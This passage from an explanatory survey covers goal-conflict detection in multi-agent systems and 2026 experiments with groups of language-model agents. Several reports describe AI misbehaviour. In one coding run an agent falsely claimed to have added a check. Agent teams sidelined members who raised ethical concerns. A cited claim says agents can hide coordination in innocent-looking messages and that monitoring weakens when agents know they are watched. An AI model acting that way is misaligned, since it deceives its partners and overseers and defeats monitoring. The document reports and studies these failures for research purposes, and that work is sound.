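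Ekenberg expects an efficient theorem prover to solve most NP-complete cases within a reasonable time, and cites a verification of the power supply in a nuclear plant. Ekenberg's 2000 journal article also classifies the complexity of the test and covers both static and dynamic conflicts. Including time makes the formulas longer, and if conflicts can come and go, as in the model of Davies and colleagues, a designer who wants to check 30 days in advance may need 30 copies of every fact.

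Checking whether separate plans fit together can be easier than Ekenberg's general test, because one bad combination of plans proves a conflict. In the general test, a suspicious state proves a conflict only if a second search shows that it has no partner. Even so, Pijper (2010), in *Coordination for Agents with Freedom of Choice*, finds that checking plans is still coNP-complete when tasks have preconditions and effects.

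### Ruling out goals from rough bounds

The stricter version of Ekenberg's test compares only reasonable goal sets, the goals that agents can reach under their decision rules. These sets depend on the agents' estimates, which may not exist yet. Ekenberg therefore lets the designer use a characterization, meaning bounds wide enough to include any estimates the agents might later give. An option that loses to another throughout these bounds will also lose throughout any range inside them.

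Suppose the buyer's designer knows only the following about next month:

- The buyer's estimates will have a weight *w* between 0.8 and 0.9.
- The buyer will rate Monday at 0.6 or more and Tuesday at 0.3 or less.
- The supplier's ratings could be anything from 0 to 1.

Monday's lead is smallest when the supplier gives Monday 0 and Tuesday 1:

smallest lead = 0.3w − (1 − w) = 1.3w − 1

At w = 0.8 this bound is 0.04, so Tuesday is inadmissible whatever the supplier says. If similar bounds leave the supplier with only Tuesday, the designer knows before either company gives an estimate that the two will miss each other.

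By the same formula, Monday's smallest lead falls to zero at a weight of about 0.77. Below that weight, Tuesday may become admissible and the prediction may fail. Ekenberg suggests using sensitivity analysis to find such thresholds in advance. A running system could then monitor the weight instead of repeating the whole analysis.

The designer learns much less from a pass on rough bounds than from a failure of this kind. The real estimates may rule out goals that the wide bounds allowed, and one of those goals may have been the only match for another agent's goal. If the designer knows only the scale and that the weights add up to 1, both days remain possible at both companies and the test passes.

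Ekenberg writes that goals excluded in this way will never become reasonable under any of the possible estimates, but the paper's definitions allow two exceptions. Suppose only one agent's estimates count, and the bounds are 0.5 to 0.8 for Monday and 0.2 to 0.5 for Tuesday. Tuesday is inadmissible, but it becomes admissible again if the agent later rates both days at exactly 0.5, because neither is then better. It also becomes admissible if the later estimates contradict each other, because no goal is inadmissible in an inconsistent frame. A lead that stays above zero, like the 0.04 in the example, rules out the first exception, and checking the frame for contradictions rules out the second.

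### The safety of an agenda

Before a vote, the designer knows which propositions the group will judge but not how the agents will vote. These propositions and their negations are called the agenda. An agenda is safe for a voting rule if no combination of individually consistent ballots can produce an inconsistent result.

Trying every combination is rarely practical. Three judges who answer ten independent questions can submit more than a billion combinations of ballots. Endriss and colleagues look for contradictions within the agenda instead of checking ballots. A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. For an odd number of judges (at least three), an agenda is safe for majority voting exactly when it has no minimally inconsistent set with more than two members.

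The court's agenda fails because of this set:

{contract, breach, not (contract and breach)}

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. By contrast, an agenda with the questions "Monday?" and "Monday by truck?" is safe because its only contradictions between different questions come from pairs of answers, such as "not Monday" and "Monday by truck". *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints* (Grandi, 2012) gives the corresponding result for constraints, which is that majority voting preserves every clause with two literals.

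When the test fails, the set it finds also shows how to produce the bad result. If three voters each reject a different member of the set, every member still gets a majority.

The size of the largest minimally inconsistent set also determines how large a majority the group needs. If no such set has more than k members, the group is guaranteed a consistent result when it accepts only propositions that get more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. This threshold can be far lower than one based on the number of questions. With 28 linked questions, the threshold based on their number was above 96%, but if the largest minimally inconsistent set has three members, any majority above two-thirds is enough.

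#### When the voting rule is uncertain

A designer may not know which rule the agents will use, so Endriss and colleagues also ask when an agenda is safe for a whole class of rules. This is a stronger guarantee than the existence of one good rule, and they think it suits multi-agent systems in which nobody knows every agent and protocol in detail.

The guarantee is hard to get. One possible rule for three voters accepts a proposition when an odd number of them accept it. The rule is strange, but it treats all voters alike, treats all propositions alike, and respects unanimous votes. Suppose one manager wants Monday by train, another wants Monday by truck, and the third does not want Monday. "Monday by truck" and "not Monday" each have one supporter, so the rule accepts both. The agenda that was safe for majority voting is unsafe under this rule. An agenda that is safe for every rule meeting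 these conditions can contain essentially no links between propositions except exact equivalence or exact opposition.

#### The cost of the check

Deciding whether an agenda is safe is Π₂ᵖ-complete for majority voting and for the wider classes of rules that Endriss and colleagues study. Verifying that a suspicious set makes an agenda unsafe is fairly easy with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a propositional formula can be true. For a set of ten propositions, one call confirms that the whole set is inconsistent, and 55 more confirm that each member and each pair is consistent. Finding such a set is harder because ten questions already give 59,049 candidates, since each question can appear as a yes, appear as a no, or be absent.

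Endriss and colleagues suggest solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, which handle "for all" and "there exists" directly, or answer set programming, a form of logic programming. Endriss, de Haan and Szeider (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Agenda Safety in Judgment Aggregation*, examine which features of an agenda make the check easier:

| Feature of the agenda | Effect on the check for majority voting |
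|---|---|
| Few propositions | the number of SAT calls depends only on how many propositions there are, though it may grow exponentially with them |
| Short propositions | still Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Each variable occurs only a few times | still Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Links between variables in the same proposition form a nearly tree-like graph | efficient |
| Links between variables in the same clause form a nearly tree-like graph | still Π₂ᵖ-complete |

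Short propositions do not help, even if each one is a conjunction of clauses with at most two literals. This is consistent with Grandi's result, because Grandi's clauses restrict the answers to simple questions, whereas here the voters judge the formulas themselves. For example, "contract and breach" consists of two one-literal clauses and is enough to produce the court's dilemma.

A designer who can choose the constraints can avoid much of the difficulty. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (de Haan, 2018) compares restricted languages by how easily a computer can find the group's decision. Clauses with two literals can express "if we use either software tool, we must buy the package". Majority voting preserves such constraints, so any rule that adopts the majority's judgments whenever they are consistent becomes easy to compute.

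"If we hire both researchers, we need another office" has three literals, so this guarantee does not apply to it. It is a definite Horn clause, which has exactly one literal that is not negated, and it has the same form as the managers' rule about hiring a driver. With such constraints, the median rule's decision remains hard to find, but the ranked agenda rule's decision stays easy to find. The ranked agenda rule takes the answers in order of support and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. If the three managers break ties in the order "Monday", "truck", "no driver", the rule accepts the first two answers and rejects the third, so the managers hire a driver.

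Some rules for combining votes are hard to compute even when the constraints are written in an easy language. De Haan shows that the rule that minimizes the distance to the voter furthest from the group's decision is hard to compute even without any constraint. Several other rules can be computed efficiently when the constraints are written as a class of Boolean circuits (decomposable negation normal form), which can also represent votes on how to spend a budget.

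### Equilibrium checking

Agents that choose separately produce no ballots to combine, so the designer has to predict their choices. Equilibrium checking, also called rational verification, assumes that they will reach a Nash equilibrium. The input is a game and a property that the designer cares about. The check then answers one of two questions:

1. Does some equilibrium have the property?
2. Does every equilibrium have it?

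In the signing example, suppose the property is "both parties sign". Both signing and neither signing are equilibria, so the answer to the first question is yes, because the property holds in some equilibrium, and the answer to the second is no, because it doesn't hold in all of them. The counterexample, in which each party waits for the other, is the useful output. A designer who asked only the first question wouldn't learn that the contract can fail.

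For the supplier and the buyer, suppose the property is "delivery and receipt fall on the same day". Both equilibria have it, so the answer to both questions is yes. But the companies may still choose different days, and the check does not cover that outcome because it is not an equilibrium. A yes to the second question therefore protects the agents only if something brings them to an equilibrium.

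A game may also have no equilibrium, as when Alice wants to avoid Bob at the pub and Bob wants to join her. Every property then trivially holds in every equilibrium, including both "Alice goes to the pub" and "Alice stays at home". The designer should therefore confirm first that an equilibrium exists, for the same reason that Ekenberg's test needs a check for empty goal sets.

#### Complexity of the two questions

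For Boolean games, the first question is in Σ₂ᵖ. To confirm that the answer is yes, a computer needs one outcome with the property and, for each agent that fails in that outcome, a proof that none of the agent's own choices would have succeeded.

A small game shows that the question is also as hard as anything in Σ₂ᵖ. For any formula ψ(x, y), the first agent controls x and accepts every outcome, while the second controls y and wants ψ to be false. If ψ is true in an equilibrium, no other y would make it false. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when some x makes ψ true for every y, which is the standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete question. The second question is Π₂ᵖ-complete, because every equilibrium has a property exactly when none lacks it.

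Games that continue over time are much harder to check. Suppose the two parties decide every day whether to sign, and the contract takes effect if both sign on the same day. In linear temporal logic, each party's goal is F(s₁ ∧ s₂). Repetition does not remove the bad equilibrium, since a party cannot gain by signing if the other never will.

With goals of this kind, both questions are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time can grow as fast as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. That is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6.

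#### The EVE tool

Julian Gutierrez, Muhammad Najib, Giuseppe Perelli and Michael Wooldridge developed EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, for such games. The user describes the moves open to each agent and writes the goals and the property in linear temporal logic. EVE then looks for an equilibrium in three stages:

1. It translates the goals into automata, which track how far each goal has progressed.
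2. For each group of agents that might succeed, it finds the situations in which the others could be kept from succeeding by their opponents.
3. It searches those situations for a course of events in which exactly the chosen group succeeds and the property holds.

If the search succeeds, the agents have strategies that form an equilibrium. They follow the planned course, and if an unsuccessful agent departs from it, the others act to block that agent's goal. In the signing game, "nobody ever signs" passes because either party can block the other by continuing not to sign.

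The second stage may have to consider every possible group of successful agents, of which there are 1,024 for ten agents. In *On Computational Tractability for Rational Verification* (2019), the same four researchers show that the problem becomes much easier when goals are restricted to a class called GR(1), which includes goals such as "if orders keep arriving, trucks keep leaving". The games assume that every agent sees the whole situation, so they do not capture uncertainty, such as when a car cannot measure how fast another is going.

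### Boundary conditions in requirements engineering

Requirements engineers state a system's goals before anyone builds it. These goals are often compatible in most circumstances but not all. Axel van Lamsweerde, Robert Darimont and Emmanuel Letier call this "divergence" in *Managing Conflicts in Goal-Driven Requirements Engineering* (1998), and use a boundary condition to describe the circumstances in which the goals conflict.

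Suppose the supplier wants a truck to leave at the next step after every order, and its insurer wants no truck to leave at the next step after ice forms:

- **Supplier:** G(order → X truck)
- **Insurer:** G(ice → X ¬truck)

Both goals hold as long as an order and ice never coincide. The boundary condition is F(order ∧ ice), which means that they coincide at some point. A formula counts as a boundary condition if it meets three requirements, given what the engineers know about the surroundings:

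1. **Inconsistency:** the goals cannot all hold if the condition occurs.
2. **Minimality:** if the engineers drop any one goal, the others can hold together with the condition.
3. **Non-triviality:** the condition does more than state that at least one goal fails.

These requirements do not guarantee a useful answer. The condition "an order on a Monday brings no truck, or a truck leaves after ice" meets them. It contradicts the two goals together but neither one alone, and it is not just a statement that a goal fails, because it leaves out orders on other days. However, it only describes ways of breaking the goals and gives no reason for them to clash. Restricting the search to events that the agents do not control, such as orders and ice, would exclude it.

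A search program generates candidate formulas and passes each to a solver for temporal logic. With two goals, a candidate needs up to four solver calls: one for inconsistency, two for minimality and one for non-triviality. Each call solves a problem that is PSPACE-complete in general, and the number of candidates is unlimited. *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification* (Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues, 2018) generates them by repeatedly altering and combining formulas, keeping those that come closest to meeting the requirements. Such a search can prove that a conflict exists, but if it finds none, there may still be one among the candidates it didn't try.

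People without training find it difficult to write the goals in temporal logic, and language models can help. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses one to translate English requirements into temporal logic. It shows which part of the formula came from which part of the sentence, so the user can correct one part without rewriting the rest.

A small mistranslation can change the conflict. If the supplier only wants a truck to leave at some later step, its goal is G(order → X F truck). An order on an icy day no longer causes a clash, since the truck can wait for a thaw. The goals now clash if an order arrives and the ice never melts, which is F(order ∧ G ice). A model that confused the two versions could produce a valid formula for the wrong goal and analyze it correctly.

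### Wrong specifications and wrong decision rules

No method can find a conflict if its input leaves out the requirement that causes it. If nobody records that a truck on Monday requires an extra driver, the managers' agenda consists of three unrelated questions. The agenda passes the safety test, but the managers can still vote for a truck with nobody to drive it.

An error in the decision rule has the same effect. In the example with rough bounds, the designer assumed that the buyer's estimates had a weight of at least 0.8. If the program actually gives them a weight of 0.5, Monday's smallest lead falls from 0.04 to −0.35, and the proof that the buyer will never choose Tuesday no longer applies. An equilibrium check can also go wrong if the agents follow fixed rankings and never respond to each other's choices.

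Checking the same description with a second method does not reveal a mistake in the description, because both methods rely on it. The designer has to compare the description with the agents themselves, for instance by running them and looking for a state or choice that the description does not allow. The table compares what each method needs and how much computation it takes in the worst case.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Worst-case cost |
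|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theorem proving** | two specifications and their correspondence assertions; for reasonable goals, also the decision rules and estimates or bounds | search for a state of the first agent with no partner | an unmatched state, or a proof that there is none | Π₂ᵖ-complete; finding a conflict is NP-complete if the first agent's state determines the second's |
| **Agenda safety** | the propositions and a voting rule or class of rules | for majority voting, search for a minimally inconsistent set of three or more | a set that can produce a contradiction, or a guarantee for all consistent ballots | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
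| **Equilibrium checking** | the agents' possible actions, their goals and a property | search for an equilibrium with or without the property | an example or counterexample, or a proof that there is none | Boolean games: Σ₂ᵖ-complete for "some", Π₂ᵖ-complete for "every"; temporal goals: 2EXPTIME-complete |
| **Boundary conditions** | goals and facts about the surroundings in temporal logic | generate candidate conditions and test each one | circumstances in which the goals clash | PSPACE-complete for each solver call, with no limit on the number of candidates |

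## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

In 2026, several research teams tested groups of language-model agents, programs that use a model such as Claude or GPT to choose actions like editing a file or sending a message. A group's failure is evidence of the kind of conflict Ekenberg described only if the agents' goals are consistent and can all be met together. Coding experiments meet this condition best because researchers can write and test a single program that fulfills both agents' assignments.

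### Coding agents with compatible tasks

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. The two agents had to add different features to the same code. Each worked on its own copy and saw only its own assignment, but could message its partner at any time. An automatic procedure then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if the merged code passed all of them.

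For each set of features, the researchers had written code that contained all of them and passed every test, so the agents' goals could all be met together. As a baseline, they gave both assignments to one agent. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of the same models working alone. The other three models also did worse in pairs. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

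Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents that named specific files and lines were better at avoiding overlapping edits, but edits that do not overlap can still be incompatible. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes even closer to Ekenberg's case. Its two agents receive requests from different people and, by default, do not know about each other. In 85 of the 155 tasks, both requests affect the same piece of code. For example, one agent must make a list's sorting ignore capitalization, and the other must let users sort the list in descending order. Each may replace the same sorting command with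 a version that meets only its own request. In the other 70 tasks, the agents write separate pieces of code that must exchange data. The exchange can fail if one piece returns a list and the other requires a dictionary.

Each shared-code task comes with separate solutions to two requests. Each solution passes its own tests, but the two fail when merged. The task also includes a third program that passes all the tests, so one program can satisfy both requests, although Mediratta and colleagues call them "contradictory".

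Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 tasks of both kinds. Three open-weight models (which anyone can download), each running in two coding tools, attempted all 155. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests. The open-weight figures are averages over the six combinations of model and tool.

| | Opus 4.8, shared code | Opus 4.8, data exchange | Open-weight, shared code | Open-weight, data exchange |
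|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent with both requests** | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| **Two agents, one after the other** | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| **Two at once, unaware of each other** | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| **Two at once, aware of each other** | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| **Two at once, with messages** | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| **Two at once, with messages and the partner's request** | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

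The researchers tried three methods of merging the code of agents working at once, including a model that resolves merge conflicts, and counted a success if any of them worked. A crude merging method therefore does not explain these agents' low scores. In 58% of Opus 4.8's failures on shared-code tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests but no merged version passed them all, so the results conflicted even though each agent had reached its own goal. In the other 42%, at least one agent failed its own tests, so poor coding may explain the failure.

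The last row helps to explain why messages helped so little. Opus 4.8's success on shared-code tasks rose from 20% to 56% when each agent also received its partner's request and an instruction to solve both problems together. Agents with an ordinary message channel could have told each other the same thing, but they often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out.

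Working in turn was much more successful and cost almost the same. The second agent can adapt to the code it finds, just as the buyer can choose the right day once it knows when the supplier will deliver. But the second agent still overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of handovers on shared-code tasks. Showing it the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, apparently because it often mistook those edits for failed attempts at its own task. Mediratta and colleagues point out that taking turns becomes impractical when hundreds of developers use agents on the same code.

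How much worse a pair of agents does than a single agent depends on how the pair organizes its work. *Relic* (2026) reports a test on 47 of the tasks that Khatua and colleagues designed, with Claude Opus 4.6 in every condition. One agent working alone completed 26 tasks, and an ordinary pair completed 13. A pair organized by the new method, in which each agent was responsible for one feature and neither led, completed 28. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to show that this pair was better than one agent, but it did not do worse, as the ordinary pair had.

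### A shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could not communicate. Four copies of the same model each managed the electricity supply of a household with its own battery. Each night, an agent could reduce its demand, use its battery and request energy from a shared reserve. The prompt included an instruction to keep the household's own supply going and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no instruction to cooperate.

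The reserve refills each day by

rS(1 − S/K)

where S is the energy it holds, K is its capacity and r is the refill rate. It refills fastest when it is half full, by rK/4. The four households together needed 11 kWh per round from the reserve. The researchers changed r so that the fastest possible refill was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round.

The experiment tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 ten times each in six conditions, for a total of 180 runs of 24 rounds each. The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full on average in the four main conditions, from 0 (never below half full) to 1 (always empty).

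| | 13.75 kWh refill | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| **Gemini-3.1-flash-lite** | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| **Grok-4.3** | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| **Computed: one planner for all four** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Computed: patient, self-interested agents** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Computed: impatient, self-interested agents** | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

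The agents drained the reserve unless it could refill as fast as they needed. At the slowest refill rate, they left it practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs. Most of the cost came in the second half of those runs, when they had to buy electricity from the grid.

The planner's result proves that the agents could have preserved the reserve, but not that every agent could have had all the electricity it wanted. At the slowest rate, the households together had to do without about 1.8 kWh per round, or roughly 0.46 kWh each out of a nightly demand of 10 kWh. The agents' goals were therefore compatible only if a goal of keeping the supply going allows small cuts.

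The researchers did not test a single model in charge of all four households, so it is also uncertain whether the group caused the failure. The computed agents in the last two rows differ only in patience. The impatient ones value each round at 90% of the one before, and the patient ones at 95%. Since patient agents would have preserved the reserve without any agreement, each model may have planned badly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same result. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not help the other two models.

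### Opinions and decisions that follow the group

What other agents appear to think can also draw an agent away from its own judgment. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, usually with 50 copies of a model in each group. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw the others' current opinions and stated which opinion in the pair it supported. It had no memory of earlier steps.

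For one pair of opinions, the researchers ran a group of Gemma 3 27B agents 25 times from each of seven starting points. When the group started evenly divided, it always settled on the same opinion. When 70% of the agents started with the other opinion, some runs ended with each. When 90% did, almost every run ended with that other opinion.

A simple formula describes how the agents respond. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

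P(m) = ½(tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and h measures its own leaning. Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. An agent in an evenly divided group then chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. If everyone else holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first less than 3% of the time. A group that starts there will tend to stay there, although each agent leans the other way.

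The unwanted consensus can last only if β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough. The limit on the size of h is

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.27 for β = 2. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limits for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for GPT-5-mini. To check the prediction, the researchers took 20 pairs per model and ran each ten times from a start where 95% of the agents held the disfavored opinion. The formula correctly separated the pairs for which the group stayed there from those for which it recovered.

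The experiment uses an evenly divided group as its baseline rather than an agent that answers alone. The agents also had no goals to achieve, so the experiment cannot show that they had jointly satisfiable goals. If each agent's leaning counts as its goal, they could all have achieved their goals by choosing the favored opinion. Their lasting consensus on the other opinion then resembles the equilibrium in which neither party signs a contract that both want.

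*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents decided alone with what they then decided after reading comments that hinted at a wrong answer. For each of 480 cases in areas such as hiring and workplace safety, four copies of a model chose whether to approve the case, block it or send it for review. All nine models were less accurate after reading the comments. Gemini-3.5-Flash fell from 78% to 61%, and Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 77% to 29%. In 47% of the cases, at least three of the four Qwen agents were right alone but no more than one was right after reading the comments.

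Each case had one correct answer, so all four agents could have succeeded together. But the researchers wrote the comments in advance, and the agents did not influence one another. The experiment therefore shows how easily a misleading impression of the group can change decisions, but it does not measure how often real groups create one. When the agents learned what the others had decided on their own, most models recovered almost all their lost accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell further, from 60% to 56%.

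### Panels of models that answer linked questions

Researchers often combine the answers of several models by majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on three sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models made many of the same mistakes, so their nine votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The study measured accuracy, not whether the panel's answers to different questions were consistent with each other.

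*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) did examine consistency, but it combined answers differently. It assigned linked questions to different models at random and compared their probability estimates. In one case, Claude gave a statement a probability of 0.84 and Llama gave its negation 0.89, though the two should add up to 1. In another, GPT gave a claim a probability of 0.74, while Claude gave 0.03 to the statement that this claim or another was true, which should be at least as probable. These are among the five worst of 1,876 cases, so they do not show how common such contradictions are.

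Neither study tests for the paradox of the three judges. Researchers could test for it directly by asking an odd number of models about two premises and a conclusion that follows from them, discarding any model that contradicted itself, and counting how often the majority answers still contradicted each other. Models that make the same mistakes would probably produce contradictory majority answers less often than the independent voters in List's model, because they would disagree less about the premises.

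### Organizations with a business goal and ethical rules

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams in which each agent had a role. In ten tasks, a consultancy of managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. In two others, project managers divided a software job among programmers, who approved each other's work. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. They scored the results on business success and ethics, using the published principles for Claude's behavior to grade the proposals.

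With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. The table shows how much higher or lower the team scored than a single agent on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| **News recommendations** | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
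| **Sepsis treatment** | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents sometimes refused to write a proposal, which gave them a perfect ethics score, but these refusals explain only about 22% of the gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. The gap was similarly large for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap, although GPT-5-mini's teams struggled to follow basic instructions such as how to format an email.

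These tasks do not test for conflict between compatible goals. Shen and colleagues designed the software tasks so that no solution could fully meet both the business and the ethical requirements. For example, the most popular articles in the news task were more likely to contain misinformation. They also did not show that any consultancy proposal could fully meet both kinds of requirement. It is also doubtful that the team members had separate goals. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that planners, executors and reviewers that serve one system have different functions but no objectives of their own.

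The transcripts show how a group can neglect a requirement that a single agent would have considered. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs and left ethical concerns out of the instructions. When some agents in the consultancy raised such concerns, others ignored them and stopped emailing them. In the same way, a team could neglect a requirement that was compatible with its other goals.

### Were the individual agents aligned beforehand?

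In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reviews four studies of groups of agents and concedes that none shows that the individual agents were "perfectly aligned before interacting". If they were not, the groups may only have exposed faults that their members already had. Großmann still concludes that aligned individuals do not guarantee an aligned group.

The objection is strongest against the study of conformity, because De Marzo and colleagues call an agent aligned if it follows its model's default opinion, whether or not developers or users would want that opinion. The experiment shows that a majority can override a default, but it provides little evidence about agents with sound values.

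It is weaker against the study of organizations, because the single agents and the teams used the same models. Human raters gave the single agents' proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams' proposals 0.38. The models' existing faults cannot explain that difference by themselves. The results for Opus 4.5 leave open whether better models would solve the problem. The gap almost disappeared in two settings but stayed the same for news recommendations, where single agents and teams improved equally.

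Großmann also describes an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues in which agents given a shared objective began to pursue conflicting goals after communicating privately. The objection matters a great deal here, because giving agents a shared objective does not prove that they adopted it. The fourth study, by Bajaj and colleagues, found that changing the order in which agents interact can change the group's decision, though not necessarily for the worse. That comparison holds the models and prompts fixed, so it does not depend on how well aligned the agents were.

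Agents need not be perfectly aligned for a conflict to count as one between compatible goals, as long as their goals can all be met together and each agent can do its own part. The coding experiments, which Großmann does not discuss, come closest to showing such a conflict. Mediratta and colleagues tested each agent's code separately and found many pairs in which both halves worked alone. Sheshanarayana and colleagues similarly counted a collective failure only when at least three of the four agents had been right in isolation. In the energy experiment, nobody tested whether one agent could manage the reserve well.

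### Detecting conflicts in a running group

A single-agent baseline shows whether a task becomes harder when several agents share it. It can exaggerate the effect of working in a group, because the single agent usually has more information than any member of the group. In the coding experiments, the single agent saw both assignments. Mediratta and colleagues also gave both assignments to each member of the pair, which separates the effect of sharing the task from the effect of having less information.

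The baseline can also miss a problem that affects single agents and groups equally. If one model in charge of all four households had drained the energy reserve too, the comparison would have shown no difference. Outside an experiment, it may also be impractical to collect everyone's requests and give them to one agent. An easier check is to test each agent's work alone and then test the combined result. If only the combined result fails, the agents' work conflicts.

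Changing the structure of a group can show which part of its decision process causes problems. Having the coding agents work in turn instead of at once more than tripled Opus 4.8's success on shared-code tasks. Shen and colleagues varied the size, roles and lines of communication of 90 consultancies and found that the gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on any of these factors. But every team still divided the work among roles, so the study could not show what would happen without that division.

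Tests on small groups of agents may not predict how larger groups behave. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction can strengthen or reverse individual preferences, or create new ones, and that these effects do not grow steadily with group size.

A group's history also affects its opinion. De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that never changed their opinion, and later removed those 35. The group kept the opinion that the added agents had promoted. A tester who always started with an evenly divided group would have missed this.

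Researchers can use logs of messages and actions to find where coordination failed. Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of the failures to agents that ignored what their partner had told them about its work, 32% to broken promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. But the agents' statements in a log can be false. In one run, an agent reported that it had added a check to the code, and its partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged program.

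Some conflicts can't be detected by reading the agents' messages. The energy agents sent no messages, and each request could look reasonable on its own, so only the falling level of the reserve revealed the problem. Agents may also conceal their coordination. Großmann cites evidence that they can hide it in innocent-looking messages and that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being monitored.

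Even an accurate record of a discussion can make agents appear to agree more than they do. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had given in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models, the researchers could still detect the premise behind some agents' original answers, although those agents no longer stated it and a reader of the log would see only agreement. Recording each agent's answer before it sees the others', as Sheshanarayana and colleagues did, would at least show whether an agent had changed its position.
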